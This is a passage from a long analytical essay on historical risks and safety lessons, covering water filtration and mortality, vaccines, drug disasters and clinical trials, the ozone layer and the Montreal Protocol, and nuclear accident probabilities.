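The two teams still disagree about deaths at all ages. Cutler and Miller accepted the data errors in their *Comment on "Re-Examining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts"* (2020) but defended their main result. They attributed much of the remaining gap to judgements about dates and populations. Philadelphia, for example, opened its filtration plants one by one between 1902 and 1909, the largest last. Anderson and colleagues had dated the change to 1906, which Cutler and Miller thought too early.

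The population figures matter more. For the years up to 1917, Cutler and Miller used death rates that the Census Bureau had published at the time, based on its guesses about how fast each city was growing. The Bureau's figure for Detroit in 1917 implied slightly over 600,000 people, but the censuses of 1910 and 1920 suggest more than 800,000. Underestimating the population inflates the death rate, so Detroit's mortality appears to drop when the series switches to better figures in 1918. *Public Health Efforts and the Decline in Urban Mortality* (2019), a reply by Anderson and colleagues, found that using consistent populations halved the estimated effect of filtration. When they also changed the statistical method and added more cities, the estimate became too small to distinguish from zero.

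Anderson and colleagues have the better case here. Cutler and Miller's estimate also holds only if clean water prevented many deaths from diseases that water does not carry. They attribute only about 5 percentage points of the 41% in their erratum to waterborne diseases. In their results, filtration also appears to have cut diphtheria deaths by almost half, though diphtheria spreads mainly from person to person. These deaths more likely fell because cities were improving in other ways when they began to filter their water, though typhoid may have left survivors too weak to fight off other infections.

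Other public health measures were little more effective. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and the US Mortality Transition* summarises the team's related studies, which found no clear benefit from treating sewage or setting bacterial standards for milk. A state sanatorium reduced deaths from tuberculosis of the lungs by almost 4%, while the national tuberculosis death rate fell from 194 to 71 per 100,000 between 1900 and 1930. Chlorinating water had no visible effect on deaths among white infants but reduced deaths among Black infants by 9%, perhaps because their families were less able to boil water.

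Anderson, Charles and Rees suggest that better nutrition and living conditions caused most of the decline, but call this "an educated guess". Like McKeown, they reached this answer by elimination. Their data begin in 1900, after many cities had built their sewers. Marcella Alsan and Claudia Goldin (2019) found that clean water and sewers together explained about a third of the decline in child mortality in Massachusetts from 1880 to 1920.

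The improvement was also unequal. *Racial Inequality in the Prime of Life* reports that in every year from 1906 to 1920, Black Americans in cities died from infection at a higher rate than white city-dwellers did during the 1918 pandemic.

### What drugs and vaccines added

American deaths from infection fell fastest between 1938 and 1952, by 8.2% a year, according to Armstrong and colleagues. Doctors acquired sulfa drugs, penicillin and streptomycin in those years. Seema Jayachandran and colleagues (2010) estimated that sulfa drugs alone reduced pneumonia deaths by 17–32% and deaths of women in pregnancy and childbirth by 24–36% between 1937 and 1943. Eric Gilliam, writing for the Good Science Project, argues that public health measures had nearly solved the problem of infectious disease before modern medicines arrived. He cites a fall in infection's share of American deaths from 37% in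 1900 to 5% in 1955, but that period includes more than fifteen years of the new drugs.

Vaccines came too late to explain much of the American decline. Measles killed about 14 of every 100,000 people in Cutler and Miller's cities in 1900. Just before the vaccine arrived in 1963, measles killed 432 Americans a year, or about 0.2 per 100,000, according to CDC's *Impact of Vaccines Universally Recommended for Children*. Crawford, in *Were vaccines relevant to 20th century US mortality improvements?*, thinks it plausible that causes other than vaccines account for 90% of the century's fall in infectious deaths. He points out that starting in 1900 leaves out most of the progress against smallpox, and that counting only deaths leaves out most of the harm from polio, which paralysed far more people than it killed. Technological progress also helped cause polio epidemics. In dirtier cities, most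 babies were infected while antibodies from their mothers still protected them. Cleaner water delayed the first infection to an age when it was more likely to paralyse.

In poorer countries, vaccines arrived while measles was still killing large numbers of children. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) estimated that vaccines against 14 diseases had prevented 154 million deaths since 1974, when the World Health Organization (WHO) launched its global immunisation programme, and that measles vaccination had prevented 93.7 million of these. It attributed 40% of the worldwide fall in infant mortality over the period to vaccination, and 52% of the fall in Africa.

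Nobody can observe the deaths that vaccines prevented, so Shattock and colleagues used 22 models to compare the world as it was with a simulated world without vaccination. For measles and polio, they simulated how the disease would have spread in each of 194 countries. For most of the other diseases, they used statistical estimation to extend existing models that covered fewer countries and years.

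A simpler calculation was enough for diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and tuberculosis. If 80% of children get a vaccine that prevents 90% of deaths among those who receive it, vaccination prevents 72% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. If 28 children still died, the estimate is that 100 would have died without the vaccine.

The total has no proper margin of error because the researchers could not carry the uncertainty in every input through to the final estimate. WHO funded the study and employs several of its authors. On the other hand, the total leaves out smallpox, influenza and Covid-19 vaccines, and the models account for better treatment making measles less deadly. Separate modelling in *Estimating the health impact of vaccination against ten pathogens* estimated that vaccination prevented 37 million deaths in 98 countries between 2000 and 2019, with a range of 30 to 48 million.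 The exact figure is uncertain, but vaccination was clearly one of the main causes of the decline in child deaths.

### Three drug disasters

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted to sell sulfanilamide, one of the new sulfa drugs, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell but never tested whether it was toxic, and no law required it to. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Federal inspectors could seize the medicine only because the company had called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. In 1938 Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

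That correction has not reached everyone. Diethylene glycol and a related chemical in cough syrup killed about 70 children in the Gambia in 2022, and diethylene glycol killed at least 20 in India in 2025. Manufacturers have known about the danger for almost ninety years and can test for it cheaply, but some do not test, and regulators in many countries lack the means to check.

The American government licensed the polio vaccine on 12 April 1955, after it had passed one of the largest medical trials in history. Within two weeks, doctors reported paralysis in newly vaccinated children, often starting in the arm that had received the injection. The cases pointed to one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories in California, which had failed to kill all the virus in some batches. About 200,000 children had received its vaccine. The live virus paralysed around 200 people and killed ten, including relatives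 and neighbours who caught it from the children.

The trial could not have revealed this fault, because it did not use Cutter's vaccine. Three laboratories had checked each batch for the trial, but after licensing the government relied mainly on the manufacturers' own tests. The government then suspended the programme, tightened the tests and required an extra filtering step to remove clumps in which the virus could survive. Vaccination resumed within weeks, and paralytic polio in the United States fell from more than 16,000 cases a year in the early 1950s to under 1,000 in 1961.

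Americans later switched to an oral vaccine made from weakened live virus, which caused an average of eight cases of polio a year between 1980 and 1994. That harm was small compared with the vaccine's benefit while polio was common. But the wild virus last spread within the country in 1979, and in 2000 the United States went back to killed vaccine.

The harm from thalidomide took much longer to discover. The German company Grünenthal began selling the drug as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it for morning sickness. More than 10,000 children were born with severe malformations, typically shortened or missing limbs. Doctors in Germany and Australia didn't identify the cause until 1961, partly because the damage appeared months after the mother had taken the pills. Rats, a standard test animal, are also far less sensitive to the drug than humans.

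The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, used the 1938 law to withhold approval. She had asked for more evidence about nerve damage in adults, a different harm from the birth defects that made the drug notorious. Even so, the American distributor had given the pills to more than 1,000 doctors to test on patients, often without the patients' knowledge. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that drugs were effective as well as safe, to notify the government before testing them on people, and to obtain patients' consent. Doctors now use thalidomide, under strict controls, to treat a painful complication of leprosy and a blood cancer.

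### Exposing a few people before many

Drug companies now have to test new drugs in stages, so that mistakes harm fewer people. They test a drug on cells and animals, then usually on 20 to 100 volunteers to look for obvious harm and find a safe dose. If that goes well, they give it to a few hundred patients, and then to several hundred or several thousand, comparing them with people who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. Vaccine trials are often larger, because healthy people accept less risk. Regulators can stop the process at any stage, and they keep collecting reports of side effects after approval.

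This follows Wildavsky's advice to sample the unknown in small doses, except that a government agency decides when to increase the dose. It also combines his two strategies, using animal tests to anticipate harm and each later stage to learn from whatever harm remains.

Regulators have improved the stages of clinical trials after failures. In London in 2006, researchers gave an experimental antibody called TGN1412 to six volunteers within about an hour and a half. All six became critically ill but survived. European regulators then advised researchers to treat one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

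Trials can easily miss rare harms. If a side effect occurs in a fraction p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is about e^−np, which is 5% when np is 3. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only risks above one in 1,000. In 1999 the makers of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it because it caused a dangerous bowel obstruction in roughly one infant in 10,000. Trials had given the vaccine to about 10,000 infants, too few to establish the risk. The makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each enrolled more than 60,000 infants in trials.

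Delaying a drug for trials also causes deaths if the drug turns out to work. Peltzman, the critic of car safety rules, argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and done more harm than good. But the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, so the law cannot have caused the whole decline, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. The law's benefits are also hard to measure, because nobody knows how many disasters it prevented.

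Staged trials work best when a drug can harm only the person who takes it. The live poliovirus in the Cutter vaccine could spread to people who had never agreed to any risk, though it did not spread far. The same problem is much more serious in experiments with more contagious microbes.

### Gains that can be lost

A person with measles infects about 15 others if nobody is immune. To keep cases from increasing, at least 14 of those 15 people must be immune, or about 93% of the population. The vaccination rate among American kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25. Coverage is uneven, so some communities are far below the threshold. The United States had more than 2,200 measles cases in 2025, its highest total in over thirty years, and three deaths. That is still far below the 503,282 cases a year that CDC recorded before the vaccine. Canada lost its official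 status as free of continuous measles transmission in November 2025.

WHO and CDC estimated that measles killed 95,000 people worldwide in 2024, 88% fewer than in 2000. But infections had risen to about 11 million, more than before the pandemic. Shattock and colleagues blame the resurgence on childhood vaccinations missed during the pandemic. The success of vaccines may also weaken demand for them, because parents who have never seen measles find it easier to worry about side effects.

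Antibiotics lose their effect because each use kills susceptible bacteria and leaves resistant ones to multiply, so bacteria adapt even as people learn to treat infections better. At one London hospital, the bacteriologist Mary Barber found that the share of staphylococcus infections resistant to penicillin rose from 14% in 1946 to 59% in 1948. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project estimated that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and forecast 39 million such deaths between 2025 and 2050 if current trends continue.

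Incentives make antibiotic resistance harder to correct. A patient gets the whole benefit of an antibiotic, but the harm from resistance falls mostly on other people. A company that invents a new antibiotic earns little from it because doctors rightly keep it in reserve.

### Covid-19

Covid-19 undid years of progress. The age-adjusted American death rate rose 23%, from 715.3 per 100,000 in 2019 to 879.7 in 2021, according to *Mortality trends in the United States in recent years* (Tabassum, Azhar and colleagues, 2026). Ahmad and colleagues report that by 2025 it had fallen to 689.2, the lowest on record.

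WHO estimates that the world had 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths beyond the number expected without the pandemic. That is almost three times the 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths governments reported. Excess deaths include deaths from undiagnosed infections and deaths that happened because hospitals were full. Many countries do not register all deaths, so researchers fill the gaps with models. The COVID-19 Excess Mortality Collaborators estimated 18.2 million excess deaths for the same two years.

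The COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them. Chinese scientists released the virus's genome in January 2020, the first volunteer received Moderna's vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, had taken about four years. Scientists had already learned from related coronaviruses which viral protein to target and how to stabilise it, and had spent decades developing the messenger RNA technology behind both vaccines.

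Companies developing Covid-19 vaccines kept the usual stages of testing but overlapped them, and began manufacturing before they knew the results. Governments covered much of the financial risk. In the main Pfizer-BioNTech trial, which enrolled more than 43,000 people, 8 participants who received the vaccine developed Covid-19, compared with 162 who received a placebo. The groups were about the same size, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases.

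Even trials this large missed some rare harms. In early 2021, doctors in several European countries noticed unusual blood clots after the AstraZeneca vaccine, in very roughly one in 50,000 to 100,000 people who received it. Within weeks, many governments had restricted the vaccine to older adults, who were in much more danger from the virus and seemed less prone to the clots.

Estimates of the lives these vaccines saved differ about eightfold. Oliver Watson and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the virus's spread to excess deaths in 185 countries, then ran it again without vaccines. They estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths in its first year. John Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) instead estimated how many people had caught the virus, how likely they were to die at each age and how well the vaccines protected them. From these figures they calculated that vaccination prevented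 2.5 million deaths up to October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4 million.

Watson's figure is probably too high, because his model assumed that people and governments would have relaxed their precautions just as much without vaccines, when many would have become more careful as deaths mounted. Ioannidis used lower estimates of how deadly the virus was and left out the protection that vaccinated people gave others by spreading it less, so his figure is probably too low. Even his lowest estimate is over a million lives saved. But WHO estimates that the pandemic caused about 4.5 million excess deaths in 2020, when few people could get a vaccine.

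## Refrigerants and the ozone layer

In 1929 doctors in Chicago reported that methyl chloride leaking from household refrigerators had poisoned 29 people, ten of whom died. The gas has only a faint smell, so a family could breathe it for hours without noticing. The other common refrigerants at the time, ammonia and sulphur dioxide, are also toxic, but their smell is easy to notice.

Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, led the team that found a substitute. In 1928 they turned to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon that do not burn and are barely toxic. At a meeting of chemists in 1930, Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it. Manufacturers later used CFCs in air conditioners, foam, cleaning solvents and spray cans as well.

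In 1974, two chemists warned that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. More of that light at ground level causes more skin cancer and cataracts, and damages crops. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018) reports that before about 1970 nobody suspected manufactured chemicals could do this. A regulator in 1930 would therefore have checked whether the gas was poisonous or flammable, and CFCs would probably have met even a requirement to prove harmlessness in advance, which Wildavsky thought too strict.

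### How a harmless gas destroys ozone

CFCs are harmless at ground level because hardly anything there reacts with them. They do not dissolve in rain, and the natural chemicals that break down most pollutants barely affect them, so they last for decades. That is long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere, the layer that begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. High in the stratosphere, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break a chlorine atom off a CFC molecule.

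That atom destroys ozone in two steps:

- Chlorine takes an oxygen atom from ozone, leaving ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- A loose oxygen atom then frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the reaction unchanged and can destroy more ozone. By a common estimate, one chlorine atom destroys about 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

Most of the chlorine is normally bound in two compounds, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, which do not attack ozone. Crutzen (2004), in *The Ozone Hole*, explains that chemists therefore expected most of the damage at heights of 25 to 50 kilometres, above most of the ozone. Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist, had warned in 1970 that nitrogen oxides could also deplete the layer.

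### What theory predicted

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, of the University of California, Irvine, published the warning about CFCs in 1974. They had worked out from the chemistry that the gases must break down in the stratosphere and release chlorine, though nobody had yet observed any damage. Rowland (1995), in *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, recalls sending an early copy of the paper to Crutzen, who invited him to Stockholm to lecture on it. The three men later shared a Nobel Prize.

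Molina and Rowland said losing 10% of the ozone could cause up to 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. They called for a ban on CFCs in products such as hairspray and deodorant. Manufacturers questioned the science in full-page newspaper advertisements, and one trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents. This account comes from Andersen and colleagues, some of whom helped run the later treaty and have little sympathy for the industry.

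SC Johnson and then Gillette broke with the rest of the industry by selling spray cans without CFCs and advertising the fact, and almost every American competitor followed. The United States banned nonessential CFC sprays in 1978. Americans had begun to correct the problem on the basis of a theory, before anyone had measured the harm. The switch was easier because the alternative propellants were cheaper. Most of Europe kept using CFC sprays, and makers of refrigerators and air conditioners everywhere insisted that they had no safe substitute.

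Meanwhile, theoretical predictions of ozone loss became less alarming. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the world's ozone. By 1984, after new laboratory measurements, its estimate was 2–4%.

### What measurements found

In May 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had dropped steeply every spring since at least 1981. The loss soon exceeded half the ozone overhead. It occurred between 14 and 22 kilometres up, where ozone is normally most plentiful. Times Higher Education's *Emission to kill* notes that Antarctica is the farthest place from where people release CFCs.

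The models did not include the icy clouds that form over Antarctica. In winter, a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air over the continent, and the clouds form when this air cools below about −80°C. The two harmless compounds react with each other on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms, which destroy almost all the ozone at that height within weeks.

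Ozone loss also grew faster than the pollution. In these conditions, the cycle depends on two ClO molecules meeting, so the rate of loss rises with the square of the ClO concentration. Crutzen calculated that when ClO grew by 4% a year, ozone loss grew by about 8%. The stratosphere held about six times its natural amount of chlorine, which made this kind of loss about 36 times as fast.

Others had seen the hole earlier without recognising it. British and Japanese stations recorded a drop of about 20% in 1981, but none of the scientists published the readings or checked them with other stations. A Japanese team reported low ozone in 1984 without realising what it meant. An American satellite had also recorded the low values, but its software flagged them as probable errors. Andersen and colleagues add that the scientists most worried about CFCs were not following the Antarctic data closely,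 because they had no reason to expect a hole there.

The theory published in 1974 gave the British team a possible cause for the ozone loss it had measured. Decades of routine measurements showed chemists that the loss was larger than the few per cent they had expected. The British team blamed CFCs before it had proof, and researchers needed about two more years to establish the cause.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

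On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty limiting CFCs and halons, which are related gases that contain bromine. The delegates acted mostly on the general theory, though the hole had certainly alarmed the public. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that they had not discussed the hole because its cause was still unproven. The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us* describes the treaty as following from growing certainty about the hole, but a research aircraft made one of its decisive flights through the hole on the day of the signing, showing that ozone vanished where ClO was abundant.

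The first version of the treaty only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s, which would not have closed the hole. But CFCs accumulate over decades, so governments could start with a modest cut and tighten it as they gathered more evidence, much as Morone and Woodhouse recommended. Between 1990 and 2016, governments amended the treaty five times to cover more chemicals and adjusted it six times to speed up the phase-outs. The damage was also reversible, since ozone forms again once the chlorine has gone.

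The industry was small enough to regulate. When DuPont, the largest producer, invited other manufacturers in 1972 to study where their gases went, 19 companies joined the research programme. Substitutes were also affordable. In 1987 experts working for the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that new refrigerants would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, which sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. A household refrigerator held roughly 200 grams, so even the most expensive substitute would have added less than two dollars to its cost. After the aircraft results, DuPont announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

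To encourage countries to join, the treaty also restricted trade with those that did not, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries the extra cost of switching. Every country in the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009. The UN's Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the treaty's members agreed on a $695 million budget for the fund for 2027–2029, with $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier years. The Secretariat puts the phase-out of ozone-depleting substances at 99.5%.

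The phase-out of ozone-depleting substances went much better than the world's efforts against climate change, largely because the problem was easier. New fluorine-based gases replaced these substances in only about 15% of their former uses. For the rest, companies found a different technology, stopped leaks or did without.

### The world without a treaty

In 2009, Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues simulated a world without regulation of CFCs and similar gases. According to NASA Earth Observatory, their model combined the chemistry of the atmosphere with its winds and temperatures, and they let emissions of these gases grow by 3% a year, as they had before regulation. At that rate, emissions double about every 23 years.

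In the simulation, 17% of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. The ozone holes over the poles lasted all year. The lower stratosphere over the tropics kept most of its ozone until the 2050s, then lost nearly all of it within about five years because the air had become cold enough for the reactions that cause the Antarctic hole. By the 2060s, the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in summer in the northern middle latitudes.

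This is too pessimistic as a forecast, because it assumes that people would have kept increasing their emissions for decades as they watched the ozone disappear. But it shows how much damage the chemistry allowed. The EPA estimates that the treaty and its amendments will prevent about 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. That figure also depends on imagining a world without the treaty, and people in that world would surely have stayed out of the sun more. Still, poisonous refrigerators never threatened harm on anything like this scale.

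### A slow and incomplete repair

The ozone hole still opens every spring, and its size depends heavily on the weather. In 2025 it was one of the smallest in over two decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) measured the peak shortage of ozone at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The American atmospheric agency NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Newman said the 2026 hole could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

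Concentrations of ozone-depleting chemicals are a better guide to progress. Over Antarctica, they have fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trest*. It also cites the 2022 scientific assessment by WMO and the UN Environment Programme, which projected that if countries kept to their policies, ozone would return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is already out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

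Recovery may take longer than the 2022 dates imply. The treaty exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products, on the assumption that very little escapes, but the leaks are larger than expected. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research finding that these leaks and spacecraft debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade.

Enforcement depends on people continuing to measure the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Measurements still have large gaps, especially in the global South. At their meeting in November 2026, the treaty's members could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations.

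The replacements have had side effects. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) contain no chlorine and do not deplete the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali, Rwanda, to phase them down. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites the 2022 assessment's projection that this would prevent 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100. The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. Many new household refrigerators contain isobutane, which is flammable, like some of the gases that CFCs replaced. Manufacturers keep the danger low by sealing only a very small amount into each refrigerator.

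### How much was luck

Crutzen thought the world was lucky that the industry used chlorine. Bromine destroys ozone by a similar cycle, but much less of it is held in harmless compounds. According to Mother Jones' *Our Lucky Ozone Escape* (2010), Crutzen noted that bromine is 45 times as effective as chlorine at destroying ozone, and later estimates are somewhat higher. With bromine-based refrigerants, the ozone hole could have spanned the globe by the 1970s, perhaps before chemists knew enough to explain it.

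Chlorine was much cheaper and more plentiful than bromine, and many bromine compounds are less stable, so a refrigerator industry based on bromine was never very likely. Mother Jones therefore overstates the role of luck when it calls DuPont's use of chlorine a "chance decision" between elements that seemed interchangeable. But the reasons for choosing chlorine had nothing to do with ozone, and manufacturers in 1930 would have chosen the cheaper element just as confidently if it had been the more destructive one. They did later sell bromine-based halons, in far smaller quantities than CFCs, for fire extinguishers, another safety product that damaged the ozone layer.

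Scientists might still have worked out the cause in time to limit the damage. The British had been measuring Antarctic ozone since the 1950s, so someone would soon have noticed a global hole, but explaining it would have been harder. Researchers explained the Antarctic hole in about two years, but they drew on some fifteen years of work on how pollutants affect ozone. In a world that had used bromine, they would have had to do much of that work while the ozone layer was collapsing, and the gases already released would have kept destroying ozone for years after a ban.

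*Global Change and the Earth System*, the book in which Crutzen's essay appeared, lists three other fortunate circumstances. Scientists had already studied the stratosphere because of plans for fleets of supersonic aircraft, the British had kept up their measurements for decades, and few people live under the ozone hole. Only the last was pure luck, since governments had paid for the research and the measurements, which proved useful against a danger that nobody had in mind when the work began.

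## Nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have had few severe accidents to learn from. Between 1955 and 2011, about ten accidents melted some or all of the fuel in a reactor. Airlines had more fatal crashes than that in every year of the 1970s. The best-known reactor accidents are Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979), Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine (1986) and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan (2011).

A reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms. Operators can stop the splitting within seconds, but radioactive fragments in the fuel keep giving off heat long afterwards. If cooling water stops reaching the fuel, it melts and can release radioactive material. Most safety equipment in a nuclear plant either keeps the water flowing or contains the radioactive material if the flow stops.

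### Deaths per unit of electricity

Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* compares energy sources by deaths from accidents and air pollution per terawatt-hour, about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes 24.6 deaths per terawatt-hour, gas 2.8, wind 0.04, nuclear 0.03 and solar 0.02. The figures for wind, nuclear and solar are too uncertain to rank. The coal figure comes from European plants with good pollution controls, and the worldwide rate could be four to nine times as high.

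The nuclear death rate is the estimated number of deaths from Chernobyl (433) and Fukushima (2,314) divided by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors generated from 1965 to 2021. Only one of the Fukushima deaths came from radiation. The Japanese government attributes the others to the stress and disruption of the evacuation, although its effects are hard to separate from those of the tsunami. According to Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?*, the explosion and acute radiation sickness at Chernobyl killed 30 people. The Chernobyl total also includes 19 people who survived radiation sickness but died later, not necessarily from radiation, and a high estimate of 384 deaths from thyroid cancer among people exposed as children, mostly through contaminated milk.

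The dispute is about the much larger number of people who received small doses. *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Over twenty years, the average European received about 0.5 millisieverts from Chernobyl and 20 from natural sources. The prediction uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk is proportional to dose, however small. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *Reassessing the Chernobyl death toll* describes a simpler calculation on the same assumption, which multiplies a total dose of 400,000 person-sieverts by a 10% risk of fatal cancer per sievert to get 40,000 deaths.

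The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no persuasive evidence of such deaths in the general population. But 16,000 deaths would be only about 0.01% of European cancer deaths, too few to detect in the statistics even if they occurred. The table shows nuclear power's death rate under each estimate of the death toll, including the Fukushima deaths in every case.

| Assumed deaths from Chernobyl | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
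| --- | --- |
| 433 | 0.03 |
| 4,000 (the most exposed 600,000 people only) | 0.07 |
| 16,000 | 0.19 |
| 40,000 | 0.44 |
| 60,000 (the highest estimate Our World in Data cites) | 0.64 |

The dispute therefore affects whether nuclear power is as safe as wind and solar, but not whether it is safer than fossil fuels. Nuclear power would match the death rate of gas only if Chernobyl had killed about 270,000 people.

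One accident can also account for most of an energy source's death rate. Hydropower has killed 1.3 people per terawatt-hour since 1965, but 97% of those deaths came from the collapse of the Banqiao Dam in China in 1975. Without that disaster, its rate would be 0.04, the same as wind's.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

Engineers can use probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the likelihood of accidents before they happen, based on the failure rates of individual parts. Suppose a broken pipe will drain a reactor unless an emergency pump replaces the water. The plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails once in 100 attempts. Both depend on a power supply that fails once in 1,000 attempts.

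A fault tree starts with the failure of the whole system and works backwards to its causes. Emergency cooling fails if the power fails, or if both pumps fail:

0.001 + (0.01 × 0.01) = 0.0011, or about one in 900

An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could happen next. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation, and the chance that a break leads to a meltdown is 0.0011, then the chance of a meltdown by this route is 0.001 × 0.0011, or about one in 900,000 per year.

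The calculation also shows what to fix. A third pump would barely help, because the shared power supply causes about nine-tenths of the risk. A second power supply would help much more, unless a flood could disable both supplies. If the analysts did not think of floods, their estimate of the risk will be too low.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) was the first large use of this method on nuclear power plants. Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed about 60 people, who spent three years and about $4 million on it. They estimated the chance of a meltdown at one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

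Rasmussen's team put the chance of a major accident far higher than officials had expected. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, reports that officials had usually thought of such an accident as a one-in-a-million event. Earlier estimates had little basis. General Electric once put the chance of a reactor failing to shut down in an emergency at less than one in 400 trillion, which a government adviser called "nonsense". Rasmussen's team also found that most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and faults that disabled several systems at once, rather than from the dramatic failures that had worried regulators.

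The study's summary was less careful, stating that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people. Critics objected that it compared uncertain calculations with well-measured risks such as plane crashes. In 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said the study's peer review had been inadequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, later argued that risk assessments assumed plant workers made far fewer mistakes than experience showed.

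There was too little operating experience to check the study's main result. American reactors of the type it covered had run for a combined total of only about 200 years, without a meltdown. If the true risk had been one in 1,000 per reactor per year, twenty times the estimate, the chance of seeing no meltdown in that time would still have been about 82%.

### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By 2011 the world had about 14,500 reactor-years of experience. *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) counts ten accidents in which the core at least partly melted, or one per 1,450 reactor-years. A 2008 industry assessment of American plants had predicted one per 50,000. The observed rate was about 34 times as high, and counting Fukushima's three melted reactors separately would make it higher still.

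This comparison is unfair because the prediction was for modern American plants. Five of the ten accidents happened before 1970, several in experimental reactors or early designs that nobody builds now. American water-cooled power reactors have had one meltdown, at Three Mile Island, in more than 4,000 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years were correct, the chance of at least one in 4,000 reactor-years would be about 18%. The American record therefore suggests a higher risk but does not refute his estimate.

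Another reason risk assessments have often been too optimistic is that many covered only faults that began inside the plant during normal operation, and so left out earthquakes and floods.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then tested how much the Fukushima accident should change the estimated risk. They used four statistical models, which gave the following chances of a meltdown per reactor per year:

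| Assumption | Before Fukushima | After Fukushima |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk has never changed | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 1,500 |
| The same, combined with an earlier engineering estimate | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 2,300 |
| The risk has fallen steadily | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 |
| Recent experience counts more than old experience | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 510 |

Because there have been so few accidents, estimates of how much this one raised the risk depend mostly on the model's assumptions. In Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's paper, the estimates range from an 8% increase to a 44-fold one, although the abstract gives a factor of ten. They preferred the model that gave the 44-fold increase, since reactors last for decades and one accident can reveal weaknesses that many of them share. But that model's risk of one in 510 per reactor per year would mean almost one meltdown a year among the world's 433 reactors,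 and there were none in the following decade.

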